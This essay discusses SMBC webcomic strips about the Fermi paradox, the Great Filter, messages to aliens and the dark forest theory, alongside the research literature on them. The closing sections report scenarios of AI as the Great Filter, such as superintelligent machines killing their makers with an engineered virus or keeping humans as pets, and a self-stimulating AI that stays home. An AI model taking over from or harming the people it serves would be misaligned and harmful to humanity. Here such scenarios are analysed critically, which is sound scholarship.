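# Zach Weinersmith's SMBC comics on the Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and existential risk

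## The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and the comic that jokes about them

*Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC) is a webcomic by Zach Weinersmith. It began in 2002, became daily around 2005, and has few recurring characters or storylines, so most strips stand alone. SMBC Wiki's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* quotes the comic's website, which lists its subjects as "life, philosophy, science, mathematics, and dirty jokes". A joke can continue in two places outside the strip. The hovertext, which Weinersmith added in the mid-2010s, is an extra line that appears when a reader rests the cursor on the drawing. The bonus panel, which fans call the "votey", began in November 2006 as a reward for readers who voted for SMBC in an online poll. Since June 2008 anyone has been able to open it with a red button. According to SMBC Wiki, Weinersmith drew hundreds of bonus panels in 2015 and 2016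 for strips from 2002 to 2008, so the panel under an early strip may be a decade newer than the strip. Both extras still appeared in August 2026, in Weinersmith's *Wants* (2026), whose hovertext is about robot overlords.

Some SMBC strips joke about why we see no aliens and about how civilizations end. Much of the serious literature on these subjects starts from the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the apparent likelihood of other civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and a civilization could spread through the galaxy in far less time than that. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) considers self-replicating spacecraft that mine material where they land and send out copies. At a tenth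 of the speed of light, they would reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth, in perhaps twenty million.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) remark in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that most people who search for alien signals are untroubled by finding none, because they have searched so little of the sky. That is a good explanation for the lack of radio signals, but a weaker one for the lack of alien spacecraft, which would have had ample time to get here.

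### Hanson's argument

In *The Great Filter*, an essay first written in 1996, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned the paradox into an argument about the human future. He begins with life on Earth, which has filled every niche it could. A few individuals are enough to open a new niche, so some of our descendants will try to settle space even if most prefer to stay home, at least while their society leaves people free to act on different views. Settlement also looks feasible, since Hanson thinks small self-reproducing machines could be making the trip within a few centuries. He gives humanity a better than one in a thousand chance of starting an outward "explosion" within a million years. Settlers would change the places they settled, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors or taking them apart, and we would notice. Yet astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies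 around us as the result of lifeless processes.

Hanson concludes that no civilization has begun such an explosion anywhere from which it could have reached us by now. Something must therefore make it very improbable that dead matter leads to a civilization that spreads visibly through space, and his name for that something is the Great Filter. He divides the path into nine stages, without claiming that the list is complete:

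1. A suitable star system, with organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonization explosion

Suppose that N stars could each start on this path and that each completes it with probability p, the product of the probabilities of all the steps. The expected number of visible civilizations is Np. If the stars succeed or fail independently, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−Np). With roughly 100 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, N is 10²². If p is 10⁻²², we should expect one visible civilization, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%. If p is ten times larger, that chance drops to about 1 in 22,000. So p is probably not much above 1/N. Hanson reaches the same bound more carefully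 in a technical appendix, counting only the origins that were early and near enough for an expansion to have reached us.

This improbability can be spread across several steps. Eleven steps that each let through one candidate in a hundred give a combined probability of 10⁻²². Hanson divides it roughly this way, with one factor for a suitable star, nine for difficult biological steps, and one for a 1% chance that humanity neither destroys itself soon nor permanently bans colonization.

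### Early filters, late filters and life on Mars

A filter is early if its improbable step lies in our past, and late if it lies in our future. The silence constrains only the product of the chances of passing each, so the easier our evolution was, the worse our prospects. If a star produces a civilization like ours with probability 10⁻²⁰, the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand can be as high as one in a hundred. If civilizations like ours arise once per galaxy, or once in 10¹¹ stars, that chance cannot be much above one in 100 billion. Hanson puts most of the filter in the origin and evolution of life, reasoning that we understand those steps least.

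We cannot infer how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the fact that it happened on Earth. Bostrom points out that every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on many planets or on one in a million billion. Biologists can instead look for steps that happened only once and took a long time after the preconditions were in place. Complex cells, for example, took some 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks.

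A second planet would be much better evidence, which is why Bostrom hopes that probes find Mars sterile. If life arose independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have arisen millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin cannot be the filter. More complex Martian life would rule out more of the steps in our past, making it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us. Bostrom writes that the fossil of something like a vertebrate would be by far the worst news ever to appear on a newspaper's front page.

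A toy example with invented numbers gives the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a filter at the origin of life and a late filter, and each starts at 50%. Let the discovery of independent life on Mars be 1% likely under the early filter and 50% likely under the late one. Bayes' rule then gives the late filter a probability of

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.25 / 0.255 ≈ 98%.

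Someone who gave a late filter a 10% probability at first would end at about 85%. With the same numbers, a sterile Mars would lower the probability of a late filter only from 50% to about 34%, so the result Bostrom hopes for is weaker evidence than the one he fears.

The example leaves out the hypothesis that the filter lies between simple cells and humans, and Martian microbes would not be evidence against that. It also leaves out the condition that life on Mars must have arisen independently of life on Earth. Hanson notes that if rocks carried microbes from one planet to the other, we would know little more than before.

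### Existential risk and the universality requirement

A late filter has to stop a civilization's progress permanently. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which could mean extinction or a permanent worldwide tyranny. His candidates for a late filter include nuclear war, engineered disease and a superintelligence with destructive goals. A collapse like Rome's does not qualify, because a civilization that collapsed a thousand times before it succeeded could still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

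Most dangers of this kind, however serious for us, would not explain the empty sky. The universality requirement is that an explanation must cover nearly every civilization, because one expanding exception could be visible. If M civilizations reach our stage and each fails with probability q, about M(1 − q) survive, and that number must be around one or less. If M is a million, q must be at least 99.9999%. A failure rate of 99% would leave ten thousand survivors, so Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) say in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it would do little to resolve the paradox.

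Asteroid impacts would not stop nearly every civilization, since some would be lucky. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate for the filter is a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and almost none survive. Several astronomers had suggested that only peaceful, unambitious societies last, but Hanson objects that they gave no reason to expect this to hold reliably enough to explain the filter. He adds that even if only one world in a million at our stage survived war or ecological disaster, most of the filter would still need another explanation.

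Recent work has made the requirement stricter by looking beyond our own galaxy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models a technology that spreads by itself from galaxy to galaxy. The model's only inputs are a launch rate, a speed and an earliest start date. At a tenth of the speed of light, with launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies, or per 10¹⁷ stars, is enough to fill half the universe by today. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. Kipping also repeats an older complaint that solutions commit the "monocultural fallacy" if they need every civilization to make the same choice.

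Filled regions in Kipping's model contain no observers like us, so we would find ourselves in an empty pocket even if nearly everything else were full. Kipping concedes that, on one standard way of reasoning about observers, our existence then tells us little about how full the universe is. His figures also count stars rather than civilizations, so Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), written for general readers, is mistaken in describing all civilizations except one in 100 quintillion as declining to build the probes. How reliable a late filter must be depends on M, the number of civilizations that get as far as we have. If early steps have already kept M low, a late filter that stops most of those civilizations may be enough, or none may be needed.

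The requirement also affects what anyone could do about a late filter. Carl Shulman, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Great Filter*, argues that our adopting a plan to avoid the filter is evidence that the plan fails, because other civilizations presumably adopted it too. Knowing about the filter would not be enough to save us, and we would need a plan that is both good and very unusual.

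### The objection from uncertainty

Sandberg and colleagues argue that there is nothing to explain. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of such a civilization. Authors usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

In a toy example, the chance of a civilization arising around a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives a chance of one in a billion per star. Among 100 billion stars, that means 100 expected civilizations and a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ that the galaxy is empty. Drawing the nine factors at random repeatedly gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because several low draws together can make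 the product very small. The midpoint calculation leaves out that possibility.

The effect is larger with the real factors, mainly because nobody knows how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let that rate vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around a generous median of one origin per habitable planet. They get a mean of 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that we are alone in it. Our failure to find anyone raises that chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations are counted. For the whole observable universe, the range is 39% to 85%. The 50 orders of magnitude are the researchers' own judgment, which one may distrust. But when they instead recombined other scientists' published estimates, they still got a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, before accounting for our failure to find anyone.

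Hanson's bound on p still holds, since a very low chance of life is an early filter, but the case for a late filter is weaker. When Sandberg and colleagues update on the silence, the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilizations falls by a factor of two at most. The silence by itself is therefore very weak evidence that we will soon die out. That result depends on our ignorance of biology, and it can fail if the uncertainty about the past steps shrinks below about seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty, so Bostrom's warning would still apply if we found it.

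*SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* also argues for a late filter, but without relying on evidence from Mars. It uses the self-indication assumption, on which one should favour hypotheses that contain more observers in one's own position. More planets reach our stage if the filter is late than if it is early, so our being at this stage favours a late filter. The conclusion depends on the assumption, and Kipping notes that no definitive theory of such reasoning exists.

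### The objection that we are early

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) disputes the inference that nobody is there because we see nobody. Its model uses "hard steps", evolutionary steps whose expected waiting time far exceeds the time available. Hanson illustrated the idea in 1998 with someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the three hardest each take about the same time, between 0.20 and 0.24 hours, so the time a hard step took does not show how hard it was.

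The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ, which strongly favours planets that stay habitable for long. Most stars outlive the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long. By this reasoning, humans look oddly early, because more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

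Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline: a civilization like ours can arise only in space that "grabby" civilizations have not yet taken. Grabby civilizations expand fast, visibly change the space they take, and hold it until another grabby civilization displaces them. A civilization that sees an empty universe must therefore be an early one. We don't see grabby civilizations because they expand at more than half the speed of light and arrive soon after their own light does. If one had started where we could see it now, in most cases it would already have reached us, and we would not be here. In the model, they control 40–50% of the universe's volume now, and our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

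A large filter remains, since only about one galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilization. How much of that filter is late depends on R, the number of quiet civilizations for every grabby one. R must exceed ten thousand for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in the whole past of our galaxy, and a civilization at our stage would then have less than one chance in ten thousand of becoming grabby. The others might go extinct, stagnate permanently or choose not to expand. Finding a quiet civilization would therefore be a strong reason to believe in a severe late filter, but the model gives no reason to believe in one as long as we find nobody. Hanson's *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021) makes this point in its title.

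The hard steps are now in dispute. Mills and colleagues propose that there were none, and that complex life and humans appeared about when Earth's changing surface first allowed them. They present this as a testable alternative, not a refutation of the older model. Watson defended hard steps in August 2025, in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, partly because they explain the Fermi paradox most simply, by making intelligence rare. Kipping thinks the criticism weakens the grabby model, although in his own calculation the universe fills without any hard steps. Mills and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that the Great Filter also depends on hard steps, because Hanson's bound requires only the number of stars and the absence of visible expansion. If the biological steps were easy on any planet like Earth, then either such planets are very rare or more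 of the filter lies ahead.

*Solar Hegemony* (2025) provides another test of the deadline by examining why we orbit a Sun-like star when small red stars are much more common. A simple cut-off date for the appearance of observers does poorly on this test because it doesn't explain why our star is Sun-like. But the odds against it were only about 2 to 1 relative to another weak hypothesis, and the cut-off was a much simplified version of the grabby model. If red stars are barren, humans look less early, but Hanson and colleagues had considered that case. They found that with six hard steps and no planet habitable for longer than 10 billion years, we would still be among the earliest 11% or so.

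*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. If machine industry can spread between stars without using energy on a scale we could detect, then an empty sky is poor evidence that nothing is spreading, and searching the Moon for artifacts may be more useful than searching for rebuilt galaxies. This weakens Hanson's premise that settlers would noticeably change what they settle, and so weakens the 1/N bound that relies on it. But quiet expansion must also meet the universality requirement, since we could notice a single loud civilization among the quiet ones.

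## Strips about aliens who hide, keep quiet or stay away

Some answers to Fermi's question suppose that other civilizations exist but avoid us. *The Fermi Paradox* (Howells, 2025), an introduction for the Planetary Society, describes two. In the zoo hypothesis, aliens treat Earth as a wildlife preserve, either because they have agreed not to interfere or because one dominant civilization stops the others. In the dark forest theory, civilizations stay silent because any that reveals its location risks destruction. An agreement does not meet the universality requirement well, since one civilization that never joined could make itself visible. Fear might meet it better, because each civilization can decide to hide without coordinating with the others.

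### The strip of 10 December 2011

SMBC Wiki's *2011-12-10* transcribes a strip in which humans debate whether to send signals into space. Finding intelligent life would be a major discovery, but the signals might alert a hostile species. The temptation becomes overwhelming once astronomers start to discover Earth-like planets, and the humans send a greeting to one that looks suitable for life and is only 30 light years away. Sixty years later a message arrives, so broad and powerful that even the most distant human satellites detect it. The aliens had similar fears, and in their message they greet invaders and recommend Earth as the place to find the tastiest life, apparently with directions.

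The timing is consistent but leaves the aliens almost no time to think, because a signal takes 30 years to reach them and another takes 30 years to come back. They seem to have betrayed humanity almost as soon as they received its signal, although humans had debated before sending it.

Humans would still have a long time to prepare. Suppose that the invaders live 50 light years from Earth and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The broadcast leaves the neighbours' planet 30 years after the human greeting. It takes at least another 20 years to reach the invaders, who then need 500 years to travel to Earth. They cannot arrive before year 550, and Earth will have known since year 60.

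The aliens' plan is to protect themselves by pointing predators at someone else. Its weakness is that a powerful broadcast also shows where it came from. Let *a* be the chance that predators, if there are any, find the neighbours when they keep quiet. Let *b* be the chance that predators come after hearing the broadcast, and *s* the chance that they then eat Earth and leave the sender alone. Broadcasting is safer only if

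b(1 − s) < a.

If *a* is 1% and *b* is 50%, the neighbours need to be more than 98% sure that the predators will be satisfied with Earth. If they expect a 40% chance of discovery anyway, they need to be only more than 20% sure. The plan therefore makes sense mainly for a civilization that thinks its hiding place is already lost. The neighbours might have concluded this from the human greeting, which showed that somebody had noticed their planet and was willing to transmit.

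As an answer to the Fermi paradox, the strip implies that civilizations are common enough to be neighbours and that fear keeps them quiet. This explanation fails the universality requirement even within the strip, because both of its civilizations are afraid and both transmit. If the rest of the galaxy behaved the same way, every greeting would provoke a louder broadcast about the greeter, and the sky would be noisy. The strip also doesn't show that any invaders exist. Both civilizations may fear something neither has ever seen, in which case the silence before the greeting is not evidence of invaders.

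The bonus panel offers a dress-up doll of Phil Plait, an astronomer and science writer. Plait calls Weinersmith a friend in *SMBC Shoots the Moon*. He also shared a strip on *Discover* magazine's website under the title *SMBC resolves the Fermi paradox*. The post's one-line description says that Weinersmith "may be on to something" and mentions language unsuitable for work and "a nod to iconic characters". The post gives no date and does not show the comic. The transcript of the December 2011 strip has no such language and no famous characters apart from Plait in the bonus panel, so Plait was probably sharing a different strip, whose proposed solution is unknown.

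### The debate about sending messages

When the strip appeared, scientists were debating the question it opens with, whether to deliberately send signals to possible aliens, a practice known as METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). A Royal Society conference debated it in October 2010, and Centauri Dreams' *A Dialogue on SETI* (2011) returned to that debate the following February. Centauri Dreams' *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2012) describes a book in which supporters and opponents of transmitting argue the case. There is no evidence that Weinersmith took the question from these discussions.

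Stephen Hawking gave the best-known warning, comparing a visit by aliens to Columbus's landing in America and its consequences for the people already there. Explain xkcd's *1377*, a page from a fan wiki about Randall Munroe's webcomic *xkcd*, cites this warning along with Carl Sagan's view that broadcasting our presence is "deeply unwise and immature". Sagan thought newcomers to the cosmos should listen first. Supporters of sending messages to aliens (METI) commonly answer that if everyone only listens, nobody will hear anything.

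The two camps are closer than this suggests. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) explains that opponents do not necessarily object to a message if discussion and consultation come first, a process it compares to writing and debating an environmental impact statement. The title refers to a more practical problem, which is that better technology lets individuals transmit without asking anyone.

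If 100 groups can send a message and each independently has a 2% chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one sends it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The message will probably go out even if nearly all the groups are cautious. The humans in the strip never settle their debate, and somebody says hello after they find a promising planet.

Real transmissions have followed much the same course. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos II* reports on a message to the planet GJ 273b, about 12 light years away, and on a symposium sponsored by METI International, an organization founded to promote such messages. The strip's humans were afraid of advertising Earth, but the tourism board of Lexington, Kentucky, worked with scientists to invite aliens to visit the city. According to Skeptophilia's *ET, call Lexington* (2024), the board sent the invitation by infrared laser toward TRAPPIST-1, a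 system of several planets about 40 light years away, so a reply would take about 80 years to arrive.

Whether such messages add any danger depends on how visible Earth already is. Howells notes that our broadcasts have travelled about 100 light years, but they weaken with distance. Explain xkcd's *1212* cites an article in which Munroe says that ordinary television and radio signals were never strong enough to be detected across most interstellar distances. A concentrated beam can be detected from farther away, so the humans in the strip do take a new risk when they transmit. The argument that aliens must already know about us is stronger when it is based on our atmosphere, which has contained large amounts of oxygen for about two billion years and could reveal life here to a distant astronomer.

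### The dark forest and its hunters

The dark forest theory takes its name from a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, which appeared in Chinese in 2008 and in English in 2015, four years after the strip. Liu's argument has four premises:

1. Every civilization's first need is to survive.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the matter available to them does not.
3. Two civilizations separated by light years cannot be sure of each other's intentions, or of what the other believes about theirs.
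4. Technology can advance in sudden leaps, so a weak civilization may overtake a strong one before a message or a fleet crosses the distance between them.

A civilization that discovers another therefore cannot safely ignore it, since it may become dangerous, or talk to it, since talking reveals its own position. The safest course is to destroy the other civilization at once and otherwise keep quiet. Howells compares such civilizations to silent hunters. The survivors are those that learned to hide and to eliminate threats.

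The argument also assumes that attacks take few resources and are hard to trace. Suppose a neighbour left alone will destroy you with probability *p*, and that attacking it reveals you to some stronger hunter, who destroys you, with probability *e*. Ignoring the resources needed for the weapon, you should attack only if *p* is greater than *e*. In a forest full of hunters, *e* may be large, and then the fear that gives you a reason to stay silent also gives you a reason not to attack.

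The theory explains fairly well why we hear no radio signals, even if some civilizations eventually break their silence. If one civilization in the galaxy does so every 10,000 years, and hunters take 2,000 years to hear and destroy it, then on average only 0.2 such broadcasts are passing Earth at any moment. We could easily have missed one, because so little of the sky has been searched.

The theory does much worse at explaining why nobody has visibly expanded. To meet the universality requirement, the hunters must stop nearly every civilization before it spreads to many stars, because destroying one planet does little to a civilization that has hundreds. They would have to watch the whole galaxy closely and strike early. But hunters that thorough would have had about two billion years to notice Earth's oxygen and sterilize the planet, and they have not. If they are less thorough, some civilizations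 should have escaped them and become visible. This seems to be the strongest objection to the theory, because the theory works only if the hunters are thorough.

A defender could reply that hunters attack only technological civilizations and ignore life without technology, which may be common. Earth has been transmitting for about a century, so a hunter more than about 50 light years away could not have heard us and hit us yet, even with a weapon that moves at the speed of light. But this reply fits badly with Liu's fourth premise. A hunter 1,000 light years away hears about a new technological civilization 1,000 years late and needs at least another 1,000 years to hit it. If technology can leap ahead in a few centuries, waiting for the first radio signal is reckless, and a frightened hunter should attack planets with life long before anyone there can build a transmitter.

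The premises about motives are also open to doubt. Hawking's comparison with Columbus draws on the behaviour of a single species. On the podcast *StarTalk*, Neil deGrasse Tyson and the astrophysicist Charles Liu discuss the idea that our fear of aliens reflects how humans have treated one another (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). The December 2011 strip illustrates this idea by giving the aliens our own fears. These doubts are a weak defence of METI, though, since even a few civilizations that resemble us at our worst would be dangerous.

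The strip shares Liu's third premise. Its two civilizations cannot trust each other, and a greeting is enough to bring on disaster. The largest difference is that its aliens broadcast, which civilizations in a dark forest should have learned never to do. The predators' motives also differ. Liu's hunters kill any civilization they locate, from a distance and for their own safety, whereas the strip's invaders would come to eat and might prefer one planet to another. The neighbours could not use Earth as bait without that preference.

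The novel does contain something close to the neighbours' trick. Its hero broadcasts the position of a distant star, and an unknown party destroys it. He then threatens to reveal the home of the aliens invading Earth, which holds them back because they know the threat works. Such a threat protects whoever makes it only while the secret is unpublished. The neighbours in the strip publish the secret immediately, so they gain no hold over the humans, who now know where the message came from and have no reason to keep quiet about it.

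The *xkcd* comic "Fish" has its own version of the idea, which explain xkcd interprets as the same solution to the Fermi paradox as the one in Liu's novel. In the comic's hidden caption, the theme from *Jaws* plays while astronomers look into their telescopes. The joke depends on the other fish knowing to stay hidden, so the comic is closer to the dark forest idea than the SMBC strip is.

### The strip of 10 June 2012

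An SMBC strip from six months later has a bleak joke about the hope that better communication would remove the suspicion on which the dark forest depends. In the transcript on SMBC Wiki, unnamed creators make a universe to explore how life behaves. They realize that two strands of life might meet and have no way to communicate, so they build a language so universal that life can even use it to talk to non-living things, such as a rocket. When life forms meet, each tells the non-living things to make the other stop, so now only non-life remains, and it can only listen.

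These life forms have a common language from the start, which Liu's civilizations lack, and they destroy each other anyway. The language helps them give orders to weapons at least as much as it helps them talk. This has some merit as a criticism of the hope that contact will be peaceful once both sides understand each other. A shared language lets a civilization state its intentions, but the other side still has to decide whether to believe it, and a dangerous civilization can easily claim to be harmless.

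The strip is set in an invented universe and is not presented as an explanation of ours. If it were applied to ours, it would explain the silence by having every meeting between life forms destroy both, but this would not cover life that never meets another. A civilization alone in its part of the galaxy would have nobody to order its rockets against it. It could keep expanding until it met someone, and by then it might be visible from far away. The strip's universe also stays empty only if the surviving machines do nothing but listen. If even one of them could copy itself and had instructions to keep going, it could spread through the galaxy without its makers.

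## Strips about civilizations that end themselves, and AI as the cause

Jokes about the end of the world tend to conflate three claims: that humanity may die out, that it may survive but lose control of its future, for instance to its own machines, and that nearly every civilization anywhere may fail in the same way. Only the last describes a Great Filter, and it is by far the hardest to support, because it has to hold for species we know nothing about. A Great Filter doesn't require anyone to die, since the sky would be just as empty if every civilization stayed contentedly at home.

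SMBC's strips about war, asteroids and robots mostly concern one species, our own, and give no reason to think that others share its fate.

### Extinct humans and captive humans

SMBC Wiki's *2012-03-18* has a partly scrambled transcript of a strip in which humans expect to die in a nuclear war, so they create a new race, superior in every desirable way, to outlive them. The war never comes, apparently because people keep finding things more entertaining than watching the world burn. The old humans then try to exterminate the new ones, who escape and return fifty years later with an army and advanced technology. But people who are superior in every way must also have superior ethics, so the old humans persuade them to make peace and celebrate with a marzipan cake, whose almond smell hides cyanide. Later a professor explains that early humans did so well because of their "dickishness", the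 field's new term for "intelligence".

*Homo sapiens* survives and stays in control in this strip. The strip may still depict an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of all intelligent life from Earth, and the murdered race may have held most of that potential. It does not depict a filter, because ruthless survivors who can outwit a superior army seem quite likely to spread. The trick with the cake works only because the creators made their successors kind as well as clever, and a machine designed only to be clever might not accept the invitation.

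The asteroid strip, *asteroid-plan* on the SMBC Wiki, is harder to classify. According to the caption, it was a mistake to put paleontologists in charge of asteroid defence. After consulting the UN, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the paleontologists announce that everyone should evolve into birds, because this worked after the last such calamity. In the bonus panel, people may remain mammals if they become smaller and furrier. In the hovertext, geologists would let the asteroid hit and examine the results when intelligent life evolves a billion years later.

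If intelligence reliably returns, an asteroid only delays a planet's first spacefaring civilization and cannot be a filter. Whether an early filter rules out the geologists' plan depends on which step was hard. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs spares complex cells, sexual reproduction and multicellular animals, so evolution would not have to repeat those steps. The geologists may well be right if the hard step was the origin of life, but they are probably wrong if it was the step from ordinary animals to tool users. If that step has the same small chance of happening each year, and the average wait is a billion years, it has a 63% chance of happening again within a billion years. With an average wait of 100 billion years, the chance is 1%. There may be no time for a third attempt, because the brightening Sun will probably make Earth too hot for complex life in roughly a billion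 years.

The plan also exposes an ambiguity in Bostrom's definition. A second intelligent species would originate on Earth too, so human extinction would not end Earth-originating intelligent life if such a species followed. The joke is the geologists' detachment about human extinction, which most people would still count as a catastrophe.

People can also survive an existential catastrophe. Readers at CIDU, a site for comics that somebody didn't understand, discussed a 2021 SMBC strip in which a human who apparently belongs to robots reads history and becomes unresponsive. The readers compared this to "bricking" a device, or making it useless without physically breaking it. One thought the human had learned how people became pets, and another thought the human despaired because people had once ruled the Earth and were now toys. Others blamed the record of human cruelty, which the robots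 might have written. The bonus panel seems to play on the advice to turn a device off and on again, which does not work well on humans. Jason (2013), in *When a robot calls tech support*, shared an earlier strip with a similar role reversal and "fatal results".

The humans in the 2021 strip are alive, and their owners may even treat them well. But if the robots keep control permanently, humanity has lost nearly all of its potential. Machines that have taken over one planet could go on to others, so space would not necessarily stay empty.

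### Garrett's argument for AI as the filter

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett claims that AI destroys nearly every technical civilization. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2024), he assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI, and later superintelligence, early in its history. He expects disaster either before or after superintelligence. In the first case, rival groups use AI as a weapon, and its rapid decisions escalate a conflict into something like a nuclear war, which destroys the machines along with their makers. In the second, the machines no longer need their makers, may regard them as a waste of energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because a superintelligence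 would gain little from slow, fragile bodies that need constant maintenance.

He thinks settling several planets would help. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the failure, and isolated outposts could test advanced AI without risking everyone. But he expects advanced AI to come first. AI is mostly a problem of computation and could surpass humans within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement could take centuries because of limits on energy and materials and the harshness of space. AI is also likely to be a key tool for settling space, so a civilization that holds back AI may delay its own expansion. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected that superintelligent machines could reach a colony before the settlers did. Distance seems to protect better against a virus or a nuclear war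 than against an intelligent pursuer.

From this race between technologies, Garrett estimates that a civilization can communicate for about 100–200 years, the factor L in the Drake equation. He takes the three astronomical factors together as 0.1. For the three factors covering life, intelligence and technology, he uses a combined value of 0.1, which he calls optimistic. The number of civilizations in the galaxy that are transmitting at any moment is then

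N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L,

or one or two. Radio telescopes that observe a small patch of sky at a time would probably miss them. In a popular article, Garrett, in *Is AI to blame for our failure to find alien civilizations?*, puts the lifetime at under 100 years. He counts from 1960, when humans could first exchange signals between stars, to 2040, his estimate for superintelligence.

Garrett's figures explain radio silence much better than the absence of expansion. The 0.01 in his formula is the number of new civilizations per year, so 50 million would have arisen in the past five billion years. If even one in a million escaped disaster, 50 civilizations could have spread through the galaxy. To meet the universality requirement, AI would have to stop all but about one in 50 million.

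His evidence cannot support such a strong claim. He expects every civilization to develop AI faster than space settlement, but he can examine only ours, and we don't yet know which will come first here. A species with a second habitable world close to its own might settle it before building a computer that could outthink anyone.

The silence also cannot confirm that civilizations are short-lived. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his 0.1. With a value of one in a million, civilizations could last a million years each and the galaxy would still contain only 0.1 of them on average. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy*, also derive lifespans from the Fermi paradox but stress that these are upper bounds, not predictions. Moreover, L measures how long others can detect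 a civilization, which may be much shorter than how long it survives. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) attributes a shrinking detection window to technological acceleration, which need not destroy the civilization.

### Would a hostile AI be visible?

Hanson had already raised the main objection to AI as the filter. He wrote in a blog post that we must allow a substantial chance of some disaster ahead, but that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis developed the remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), crediting Katja Grace with a fuller treatment before his. An AI that destroyed its makers and spread to other stars would itself be an expanding civilization, and we see none.

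Suppose that M civilizations within view reach our stage. Let h be the fraction that settle space under their own control, and u the fraction whose AI takes over and then spreads. The empty sky requires

M(h + u) ≲ 1.

If M is a million, a takeover followed by expansion must be rarer than about one in a million, and something else must stop nearly every civilization. If M is one, u could be 90% without contradicting anything we observe. So the more confident we are of a late filter, the less we should expect an AI of this kind to be our main danger. Lewis also argues the converse, that anyone who thinks such an AI is the main danger should put most of the filter in the past. He notes that intelligent life could be extremely rare and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving its own AI. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for worrying about AI.

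Lewis's argument also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* wrote that people around the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, had always thought that a hostile AI makes the puzzle worse. The commenter suspected that critics expected those people to endorse any argument that made AI sound more threatening.

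Garrett's paper contains much of the objection, since he says that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He treats the absence of such civilizations as further evidence for a filter, but their absence counts against the version in which a superintelligence survives its makers. Centauri Dreams made this point about his successor machines, and one reader there found it illogical that an AI able to help with space exploration would not explore space itself.

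One answer to this objection is that the AI perishes too. In his popular article, Garrett imagines nations ceding power to competing military systems, whose war destroys everyone, including the systems themselves. But then the filter is a war fought with AI, and superintelligence may never appear. A commenter on LessWrong's *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* suggested, as pure speculation, that an AI might become capable enough to destroy its makers but remain so prone to error that it later destroys itself. Either kind of self-destruction would have to happen almost every time, since a single surviving machine could have billions of years to spread. It would also have to happen early. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it comes after a civilization has developed self-replicating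 probes.

The AI might also survive but stay at home. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of wireheading, in which an AI stimulates its own reward signal and needs few outside resources. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov has proposed that AI would make civilizations more rational and so less inclined to expand. According to Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, he thinks a truly rational AI would reject romance, conquest and prestige as reasons for space travel.

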